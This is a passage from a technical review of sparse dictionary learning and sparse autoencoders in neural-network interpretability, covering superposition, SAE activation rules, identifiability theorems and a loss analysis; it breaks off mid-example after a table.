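# Sparse dictionary learning for interpreting neural networks: recovery guarantees, feature absorption and dead neurons

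## What sparse dictionary learning is meant to recover

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for writing each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, the dictionary. Vision researchers used it in the 1990s to find the building blocks of natural images. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained neural networks by analysing their internal computation, now apply it to vectors that a network produces. They hope that each dictionary entry matches one concept the network works with, such as legal terminology or the possessive apostrophe. An engineer could use such a dictionary to detect a concept while the network runs, or to change the network's behaviour by strengthening or weakening the concept. Both uses depend on the dictionary recovering concepts that were already in the network.

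### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the activations that pass from layer to layer have 512 numbers each. Interpreting those numbers one at a time rarely works. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single coordinate of a small model's activations that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

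The usual alternative is to look for directions instead of coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split this linear representation hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that an activation breaks up into features whose meanings do not depend on one another. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength on the current input:

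x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the strengths can be any function of the text, however complicated. The classic evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

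Theorists usually add a few assumptions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that every direction has length one and that every strength is non-negative and zero on most inputs. The true features are the directions and strengths that generate the activations under these assumptions. Experimenters know the true features of synthetic data because they choose them, but nobody knows those of a language model, and researchers have not settled whether they exist. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Some researchers model concepts as subspaces or curved surfaces rather than single directions.

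A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference: when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if features are rarely active, because they are then rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues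 say it is very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to large models.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show what the method is up against. If the three are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The same procedure then identifies the right two features but gives each a strength of ½ instead of 1. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero.

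The discussion so far assumed a known dictionary. Someone who sees only the activations must also find the triangle. Because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, and likewise for the other pairs, the reversed triangle −w₁, −w₂, −w₃ also reproduces every activation exactly with non-negative weights. It needs two vectors where one true feature is active and one vector where two are. If a share p of the inputs has two active features and the rest have one, the true triangle uses 1 + p vectors per input on average and the reversed one uses 2 − p. Reconstruction error is zero for both, so it can't distinguish them. Choosing the sparser triangle recovers the true one only when p is below one half.

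### The sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) aim for a dictionary in which each direction that generated the activations has a closely matching vector. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network.

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x, with d numbers, into a code z with m numbers, where m is usually much larger than d. Each of the m units is a latent. The matrix E has one row per latent, which detects the latent's pattern, and the activation rule σ sets most of the code to zero. The second line is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction x̂ from the columns of D. Those columns are the dictionary, and each of them is an atom. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these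 to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the trade-off between this error and sparsity. Two common measures of sparsity are L0, which counts the non-zero entries of a code, and L1, which sums the absolute values of its entries.

Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, trained on 8 billion activations from a 512-dimensional layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

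An SAE's encoder is deliberately weak. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, and older methods approximate it with a separate search for every input. An SAE instead computes each code in a single pass, which scales to billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also chose a weak encoder because a stronger search might recover features that the network itself cannot access. But a single pass can be less accurate. In the triangle example, it found the right pair of features but halved their strengths.

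SAEs differ mainly in their activation rule. The original choice is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with an L1 penalty. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of the active latents as well as their number. For a single atom of length one and a feature of true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest when the latent's value z is a − λ/2. The latent therefore underestimates its feature by λ/2 on every input where it fires, an effect called shrinkage. Halving a latent's value and doubling its atom would also cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds every atom at length one.

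TopK drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input, zeroes the rest, and trains on reconstruction error alone, so researchers can set L0 directly instead of tuning it through λ. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs better than ReLU at equal sparsity. But a token with three active features gets the same k as a token with forty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The choice of k can greatly affect recovery. In a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 true features, TopK's recovery rate was 98.4% at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50 (cited in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026).

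JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. It passes values above θ unchanged and sets everything else to zero. Suppose a latent computes 1.0 when its feature is present and 0.2 when only interference reaches it. ReLU lets the 0.2 through. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.2 removes this false activation but also reduces the real feature's value to 0.8. JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 returns 0 and 1.0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU with a direct penalty on L0. Shifting θ slightly changes nothing on almost any single input, so gradient descent has no signal to follow. They therefore estimated the slope of the average loss from the values in a narrow window around the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at equal sparsity.

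Tang and colleagues point out that under all these rules, each entry of the code is either zero or exactly the value the encoder computed. That lets a single theory cover them, along with two relatives of the SAE that change the input or the output. A transcoder takes the input of one of the network's layers and predicts that layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace computation through a model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which encodes activations from several sources, such as different layers, into one shared code and reconstructs them all from it.

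### From image patches to language models

Combining a reconstruction error with a penalty on activity comes from vision science. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field proposed that any natural image is a sum of a small number of elements from a large set. They learned 192 elements from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the elements were small oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced elements like these.

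They also composed artificial images from elements they had picked themselves, including some that were not perpendicular to each other, and the algorithm recovered them. This result matters more here than the edges do because it is a recovery test in the modern sense, though on data that suited the algorithm. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case with more elements than dimensions, which superposition requires.

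Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of a language model in 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues then tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The approach became popular in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models. The latents scored higher on an automated interpretability test than principal components or random directions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a one-layer model.

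### Four claims about a dictionary

People tend to make four claims together about a trained dictionary: it reconstructs well, its latents look interpretable, retraining would give the same latents, and the latents are the features the network uses. The evidence for each claim is different, and a dictionary can satisfy one and fail another.

Good reconstruction is the easiest property to measure but the weakest evidence of recovery. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary using one atom per input could reconstruct perfectly by placing an atom at every point of the space, yet contain no structure. Tang and colleagues produced a less artificial failure on synthetic data with four true features, where the loss was close to zero but none of the learned directions matched a true feature. How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues put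 the reconstructions from their largest SAE back into GPT-4, the model kept 98.2% of its performance relative to a baseline of deleting the activations, but its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

To compute an interpretability score, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and uses that description to predict where else it will fire. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so a readable description can still be inaccurate. A high score can also go to a description that is far too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" still scores highly. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Heap and colleagues,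 raise the more basic worry that SAEs sometimes reach similar average scores when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that a latent could reveal.

If two training runs reach the same loss with different dictionaries, at most one of the dictionaries can be the true one. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all find the same wrong dictionary. In the triangle example with p above one half, every run that found the sparsest exact solution would return the reversed triangle.

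Most users want to know whether the network uses a feature. Even perfect recovery cannot establish this, because a direction can be present in the activations without later layers using it. Bricken and colleagues observe that SAE training ignores a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent check. The usual check, editing a latent to see whether the output changes as predicted, is good but not conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction combined a component that tracks the concept but does not affect the output with one that can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit changed the answer through a route the network had not been using. The opposite error also occurs, since deleting a feature the network uses may not change the output if the network has a backup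 route.

### Questions for judging a dictionary

These claims can be divided into narrower questions, and it helps to order them so that each answer limits what the later ones can show.

1. Do the data determine the dictionary? If two dictionaries explain the activations equally well and equally sparsely, no algorithm can know which is true. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which this cannot happen.
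2. Is the training loss lowest at the true features, or does a rival like the reversed triangle achieve a lower one?
3. Does training reach the lowest loss, or stop somewhere worse?
4. What does the best possible dictionary look like when real data break the assumptions, for instance because concepts tend to occur together?
5. Why does feature absorption occur, where a latent for a general concept stays silent because a more specific latent has taken over its work, and what does it cost to reduce it?
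6. Why do some latents stop firing altogether, becoming what the field calls dead neurons, and what keeps them alive?
7. How much do SAEs recover on synthetic data, where the true features are available for comparison?
8. What can anyone check on the activations of a real language model, where they are not?

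## When the data determine the dictionary

Whether the data determine the dictionary is a question of identifiability. Mathematicians study whether an activation has only one sparse code in a known dictionary, and, if the dictionary is unknown, whether another one would also fit the data. Let d be the number of dimensions, m the number of atoms, and k the largest number of atoms active on any input. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries.

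### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set in which one atom is a weighted sum of the others. Every k-sparse code is unique if and only if the spark is larger than 2k. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent and the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, some weighted sum of at most 2k atoms is zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for one activation.

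In the triangle example, any two directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and sparse codes are guaranteed to be unique only for k = 1. If two features can be active, the same vector can be written as w₁ + w₂ or as −w₃. An SAE with non-negative codes rules out the second form, but the classical theorems allow negative strengths, so their guarantees do not reflect this advantage.

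Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that computing the spark is NP-hard. Coherence is a cheap substitute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, written μ, and computing it takes one comparison per pair. It also gives a lower bound on the spark. Take any dependent set of s atoms of length one, with c₁w₁ + … + cₛwₛ = 0, numbered so that c₁ has the largest absolute value. The dot product of this equation with w₁ gives

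c₁ = −(c₂⟨w₂, w₁⟩ + … + cₛ⟨wₛ, w₁⟩)

Each of the s − 1 terms on the right has size at most μ|c₁|. So |c₁| ≤ (s − 1)μ|c₁|, which means s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is at least this large, and every k-sparse code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The triangle has μ = ½, so the rule gives k < 1.5, the same answer as the spark.

A unique code may still be hard to find. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) describes an earlier result that choosing the exact reconstruction with the smallest L1 norm finds the right code whenever k ≤ 1/(2μ). That is almost the same limit, and a computer can solve the L1 problem efficiently.

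### An example with 4,096 atoms

Consider 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active on each input, which are ordinary sizes for an SAE on a small language model. So many atoms can't all be nearly perpendicular, and the Welch bound gives the lowest coherence they could have. The matrix DᵀD holds the dot products of all pairs of atoms. Its rank is at most d and its diagonal sums to m, which forces its squared entries to sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m of this, and each of the other m(m − 1) entries contributes at most μ². Rearranging gives

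μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For the example, μ is at least 0.0325, so the coherence rule covers k up to 15 at best. A typical dictionary has much higher coherence. 4,096 random directions form about 8.4 million pairs, and the closest pair usually has a cosine similarity of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to k = 3. Covering k = 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, which the Welch bound rules out for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

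Codes with 40 active atoms can still be unique, because the rule is sufficient but not necessary. The spark gives a much higher limit on k. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that in almost every dictionary with d ≥ 2k, all sets of 2k atoms are linearly independent. In this example, a dictionary drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has unique codes for k up to 384 with probability one.

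### Restricted isometry

The trouble with the spark is that it only detects exact dependence. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, but swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by only 0.017, so noise of that size hides which one was active. The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how close a dictionary comes to this kind of failure. As Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) define it in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, a dictionary has the (s, δ) property if

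(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. In other words, any s atoms behave roughly like perpendicular directions.

Set s = 2k, and suppose two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within an error η. Their reconstructions are at most 2η apart, so the left-hand inequality, applied to the difference between the codes, gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2η/√(1 − δ)

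With δ = 0.5, the codes differ by at most 2.8η. If two atoms in the dictionary are one degree apart, δ is above 0.9998 and the bound grows to at least 162η.

RIP is less strict than low coherence because overlaps between atoms can cancel. For 80 atoms at the Welch bound, the coherence argument must cover the worst case, in which 79 overlaps of 0.0325 all have the same sign. They add up to 2.6, which is more than the atom's own contribution of 1. In most dictionaries the overlaps vary in size and sign. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory puts ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖² between about 0.46 and 1.75, well above zero. According to Arora and colleagues, guarantees based on coherence need d to grow with k², while those based on RIP only need it to grow with k log(m/k). In the example k log(m/k) is about 185, roughly a quarter of d. Whether that is enough depends on a constant that the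 general theory does not specify.

RIP is hard to check. The range from 0.46 to 1.75 describes a typical set of 80 atoms, but RIP must hold for every such set, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them. Bandeira and colleagues proved that no efficient test exists unless P = NP, by showing that such a test would also solve the spark problem. Their argument uses a matrix with whole-number entries. If a set of its columns is independent, the determinant of the matrix of their dot products is a positive whole number, so it is at least 1. This keeps ‖Dz‖² above a tiny threshold that can be calculated in advance. A RIP test with δ set according to that threshold would then separate independent columns from dependent ones. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) shows that even estimating the range of s and δ for which a matrix has RIP is NP-hard beyond a certain accuracy.

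These are worst-case results, so some dictionaries may be easy to check. Disproving RIP can be easy, since one bad set of atoms is enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained SAEs often contain both an atom and a close approximation of its negative. Activating both gives a reconstruction near zero, which violates RIP. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition that covers only the combinations of atoms an SAE actually produces.

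### Uniqueness of an unknown dictionary

When the dictionary is also unknown, the data can determine it at best up to the order and scale of its atoms, because reordering or rescaling the atoms and adjusting their strengths to match produces the same data. In the classical theorems, an atom and its negative are also equivalent. Under that convention, the triangle and the reversed triangle from the earlier example are the same dictionary. They are different dictionaries for an SAE only because its codes must be non-negative.

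Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. They assume that the true dictionary, which has m atoms, has spark above 2k, that every code is k-sparse, and that there is no noise. Given enough suitable inputs, any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes must match the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms. It does not have to meet any other condition. The theorem does not provide a way to find the dictionary.

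The case k = 1 shows why this works. When the data contain one nonzero input for each of the m true atoms, each input lies on the line through its atom. Any other dictionary that reproduces the input with a single atom must therefore have an atom on that line. No two true atoms are parallel, so the other dictionary needs a different atom for each line. It has only m atoms, so each must be a multiple of a true atom.

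For larger k, the argument uses subspaces instead of lines. The support of a code is the set of atoms it uses, and there are C(m, k) ways to choose a support of size k from m atoms. If k·C(m, k) inputs share one true support, at least k of them must also share a support in the rival, which has only C(m, k) supports. If their strengths are varied enough, those k inputs span the subspace of the true support, so the rival's atoms in the shared support must span it too. Once the subspaces match, their intersections can be used to match the atoms. With k = 2, for example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in the line of atom 1.

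In the example, C(4096, 40) is about 3 × 10⁹⁶. Repeating the argument for every support takes k·C(m, k)² inputs, or about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴. If the strengths are random, Hillar and Sommer need only k + 1 inputs per support, but that is still 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ in total. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, which can have at most 8 billion different supports. The theorem therefore can't apply literally to any SAE of this size.

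Garfinkle and Hillar removed some of these requirements. Their theorem allows for noise, and below a threshold, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the noise. It also requires far fewer supports. If the atoms are arranged in a circle, the 4,096 runs of 40 neighbouring atoms are enough. However, each support needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) inputs, so the total is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ inputs.

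### Fewer samples with random supports

These numbers are sufficient, but Hillar and Sommer mention experiments in which much less data was enough. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove that much less data can be enough when the supports are random. They assume an invertible dictionary of d atoms in d dimensions, no noise, and features that are active independently with the same probability θ. Strengths are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. About d log d inputs then make the dictionary unique with high probability, even if θ stays constant as d grows. For very sparse data, the number of inputs can't be of a lower order, because every atom has to appear at least once.

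Their proof relies on how often each feature is zero. In an invertible dictionary, each feature has an exact linear readout, a weighted sum of the 768 coordinates that equals the feature's strength on every input. If 40 of the 768 features are active on average, the readout of a single feature is non-zero on 5.2% of inputs, while a readout that mixes two features is non-zero on about 10.1%. The sparsest readouts are therefore the true features. This argument does not apply in superposition, because 4,096 overlapping features generally have no exact linear readouts in 768 dimensions.

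Spielman and colleagues also turn the proof into an algorithm, ER-SpUD. It looks for the readout whose values across all inputs have the smallest L1 norm, and rules out zero by requiring the values on two chosen inputs to sum to one. Repeating this for many pairs recovers every feature with high probability if an input has no more than about √d active features and there are about d² log² d inputs. Above roughly √(d log d) active features, readouts that mix many features have a smaller L1 norm than the true ones and the method fails, so the data can determine a dictionary that this algorithm cannot find. Later work reduced the number of inputs needed but left this limit on sparsity unchanged. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) both show that about d log d inputs suffice for a modified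 version.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, study the L1 criterion, which selects, among all dictionaries with unit-length atoms that reconstruct the data exactly, the one whose codes have the smallest total L1 norm. They ask when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the total. Their theorem also assumes m = d, no noise, independent supports and Gaussian strengths, and it requires about d log d inputs. It also limits the overlap between atoms. If each feature is active with probability p, the square root of the sum of each atom's squared dot products with all the others must be below about 1 − p. With 768 atoms and p = 5.2%, this permits dot products of up to 0.034 if all are equal.

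A local minimum is a weaker result than uniqueness, because a different dictionary might have a lower L1 norm or be another local minimum where training gets stuck. In two-dimensional experiments, Gribonval and Schnass found no such dictionaries when the data were sparse enough and the atoms did not overlap too much. They left dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions as an open problem.

Arora and colleagues handle that case with a polynomial-time algorithm. It first finds pairs of inputs that share an atom. If two inputs share none, their dot product contains only small overlaps between different atoms, which have random signs and mostly cancel, so a large dot product indicates a shared atom. The algorithm then groups inputs that share an atom, with each input belonging to several groups, and finds the direction in which each group varies most. For this to work, k can be at most a constant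 times the smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/(μ log d). Active strengths must average zero, but none can be close to zero. Three features may be active together more often than if they were independent, but only by a constant factor. The algorithm tolerates Gaussian noise if there are more inputs.

The table applies these results to 768 dimensions. C is a constant, unspecified by the theorems, that differs between entries. Inputs are for k = 40 except where noted.

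| Result | What it proves | Atoms | Largest k | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | uniqueness | 4,096 | 384 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | uniqueness up to noise | 4,096 | 384 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness theorem | uniqueness | 768 | C × 768 | C × 5,100 |
| Spielman and colleagues, original ER-SpUD | an algorithm succeeds | 768 | C × 28 | C × 26 million (k below the limit) |
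| Gribonval and Schnass | local minimum of L1 | 768 | depends on overlaps | C × 5,100 |
| Arora and colleagues | an algorithm succeeds | 4,096 | C × 4.6 at the Welch bound | C × 9 million (k = 4) |

None of these results covers 4,096 atoms with k = 40 and a realistic amount of data. The theorems that allow so many active features either need an impossibly large number of inputs or exclude superposition. Arora and colleagues' algorithm needs a realistic number of inputs, but only for much sparser codes. All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE's dictionary might still be identifiable.

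### Assumptions that language data strain

Even at the sizes they cover, the theorems assume data much tidier than a language model's activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) assumes no data-generating process, because network representations are so heterogeneous.

The assumption of independent supports is probably the least realistic. Suppose one feature represents Python code and is active on 1% of tokens, and another represents a particular Python keyword and is active on 0.1%. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.001% of tokens. If the keyword appears only in Python code, the true figure is 0.1%, a hundred times higher, and this ratio grows as the general feature gets rarer. Arora and colleagues have a second theorem that allows more co-occurrence, but it recovers the atoms only approximately and limits k to a constant times 5.5 in the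 example, even at the Welch bound. If two features are always active together, the data determine at most the plane that contains them, and other pairs of directions in that plane can fit equally well, so Nelson and colleagues require that no two atoms always occur together.

The signs of the strengths also matter. The random models of Spielman and colleagues, Gribonval and Schnass, and Arora and colleagues all have strengths that average zero, which helps overlaps cancel in the test for shared atoms. SAE codes are usually non-negative, so these overlaps could add up instead.

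Exact sparsity is another strong requirement. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem requires every input to have at most k active features. If features are instead active independently at random, the number can vary, but not by much. With an average of 40, about 95% of inputs would have between 28 and 52 active features. Nobody knows the true distribution for a language model, but the counts for a token in a simple list and a token in a dense legal argument could plausibly differ by more than that. Arora and colleagues also exclude faint features by requiring every active feature to have a strength of at least 1 in their units.

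In practice there is always noise, because SAEs never reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Arora and colleagues allow for noise that is random and unrelated to the dictionary, but an SAE's reconstruction error can contain whole features that the dictionary lacks, and these recur whenever the same concept appears.

Most of the theorems assume that the number of atoms is known, but SAE builders have to choose a dictionary size without knowing how many features there are. Garfinkle and Hillar show that a dictionary with too few atoms can't fit the data within their noise limit, and that one with too many still contains some of the true atoms. But with the circular arrangement of supports and k = 40, each extra atom reduces the number of true atoms that the theorem guarantees by 39. For a dictionary of 4,201 atoms, which is 105 too many, the theorem guarantees only that it contains at least one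 of the original 4,096.

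## Whether the training loss is lowest at the true features

The uniqueness theorems consider only dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly using k-sparse codes. SAE training lowers a loss without this restriction, so a wrong dictionary could have the lowest loss even when the data determine the right one. Tang and colleagues analyse this loss directly in a paper first posted in December 2025 as *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They later revised one of its central claims.

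### One loss for three methods

The theory makes four assumptions about the data:

1. Each activation is a weighted sum of n true directions wᵢ.
2. The strengths aᵢ are never negative.
3. Each feature is inactive with probability at least S, so it is active with probability at most p = 1 − S.
4. The directions have length one, and no two of them have an inner product above M.

In the revised version, M limits only positive overlaps, so two features can point in opposite directions. The December version also required every feature to match a concept that people can interpret, but the proofs don't use this requirement.

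The loss is the average of

‖y − Dσ(Ex)‖²

where x is the encoder's input and y is the target. For an SAE or a crosscoder, y is x itself, and for a transcoder it is the output to be predicted. Tang and colleagues assume that y is a sum of the same n features with the same strengths, but with its own unit-length directions vᵢ. That is a lot to ask of a transcoder. If the layer computes something new, its output contains a feature that has no direction in its input.

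This loss has no offsets and no sparsity penalty. Only the activation rule σ keeps the codes sparse.

### One feature at a time

Inputs with several active features are difficult to analyse because σ acts on all of them together. Tang and colleagues therefore split the loss by the number of active features. Inputs with none contribute nothing. If feature i is active alone, the encoder receives aᵢwᵢ and the target is aᵢvᵢ, so the strength comes out as a factor aᵢ². Dropping all inputs with two or more active features leaves the approximate loss

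Σ qᵢ‖vᵢ − Dσ(Ewᵢ)‖²

The weight qᵢ is the probability that feature i is active alone, times its average squared strength when active. Factoring out the strength this way is valid for ReLU and TopK, because doubling the input doubles the code. It isn't exact for JumpReLU, which Tang and colleagues also include. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a latent that matches its feature returns 1 at strength 1 but 0 at strength 0.3.

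Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the error of this approximation by n²Cp², where C is the largest squared error on any input. The bound holds because two independent features are both active with probability at most p², and there are fewer than n² pairs. The four assumptions do not include independence, but Tang and colleagues mention it under limitations.

The loss is an average of errors that are each at most C, so an upper bound of C or more adds no information. The bound reaches C at p = 1/n, when one feature is active on average.

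| True features | Average number active | Inputs with two or more active | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.01C |
| 1,000 | 1 | 26% | C |
| 1,000 (Tang and colleagues' benchmark) | 10 | 99.95% | 100C |
| 4,096 | 40 | nearly 100% | 1,600C |

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they need p below 1/n and that the bounds may get much worse above it. Their synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, so its p is ten times that limit. The approximate loss leaves out 99.95% of the benchmark's inputs, so the problem there is more than a loose bound. In the row where the bound is useful, about 90% of inputs have no active feature, which seems implausible for text. The theorems that follow from the approximation describe a limiting case, and each of their conclusions needs a separate check on inputs with several active features.

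### The loss at the true features

Theorem 3.3 evaluates the approximate loss at the solution that users hope for. If there are at least n latents, let the first n encoder rows be the true directions wᵢ, let their decoder columns be vᵢ, and set everything else to zero. When feature i is active alone with strength 1, its own latent has the value 1. Every other latent k receives the inner product ⟨wₖ, wᵢ⟩. ReLU removes the negative ones, but the positive ones leak into the reconstruction. Each leak has size at most M and there are fewer than n of them, so the reconstruction is off by less than nM. Summing the squares over all features gives a loss of at most

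n²M² Σ qᵢ

A dictionary of zeros reconstructs nothing, so its loss is Σ qᵢ. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over zeros only if nM is below 1. On the benchmark, n is 1,000 and M is 0.1, so the bound is 10,000 times the loss of the all-zero dictionary. The December version described the loss as proportional to the squared overlap, which omitted the factor n².

The true loss could be far below the bound, so we can estimate it for a typical case, a ReLU SAE with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a positive overlap with about 2,048 others, and the squares of these overlaps average 1/768. Through these overlaps, the other features add 2,048/768, or about 2.7, to the reconstruction along the feature's own direction, and about 2.7 to the squared error in other directions. The total squared error is 2.7² + 2.7, or about 10, compared with 1 for a dictionary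 of zeros, so the true features are far from minimizing the loss in this setting.

Different encoder rows would not solve the problem. A ReLU latent without an offset fires on every input on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. It would respond to only one feature if the other 4,095 all lay on the other side, which practically never happens with random directions in 768 dimensions. Offsets can suppress the unwanted activations, but they also shrink the values of features that are present.

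Top-1, the TopK rule with k = 1, does better with the same dictionary. A unit vector's inner product with itself is 1, and with any other unit vector it is smaller, so the right latent always has the largest value. Top-1 keeps only that latent, so the error for a single active feature is zero for any M. An SAE's loss always depends on both the dictionary and the encoder, so a wrong dictionary that suits the encoder can have a lower loss than the true one. Nelson and colleagues make the related point that learning to map activations to sparse codes is difficult even when the dictionary is known and fixed. They cite 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun that used a specialized recurrent network for this mapping.

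### Zero loss without recovery

Theorem 3.4 asks when the approximate loss is exactly zero. Since it is a sum of squares with positive weights, every term has to vanish:

vᵢ = Dσ(Ewᵢ) for every feature i

The weights are positive only if every feature is sometimes active alone. A feature for a Python keyword that appears only in Python code is never active alone, so its weight is zero and the condition doesn't apply to it.

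The condition requires the SAE to reconstruct each feature correctly, but it doesn't limit how many latents contribute. Suppose the data has two dimensions and two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has three latents with the following rows and columns.

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column | Value for feature 1 | Value for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
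| 2 | (1, −1) | (½, −½) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−½, ½) | 0 | 1 |

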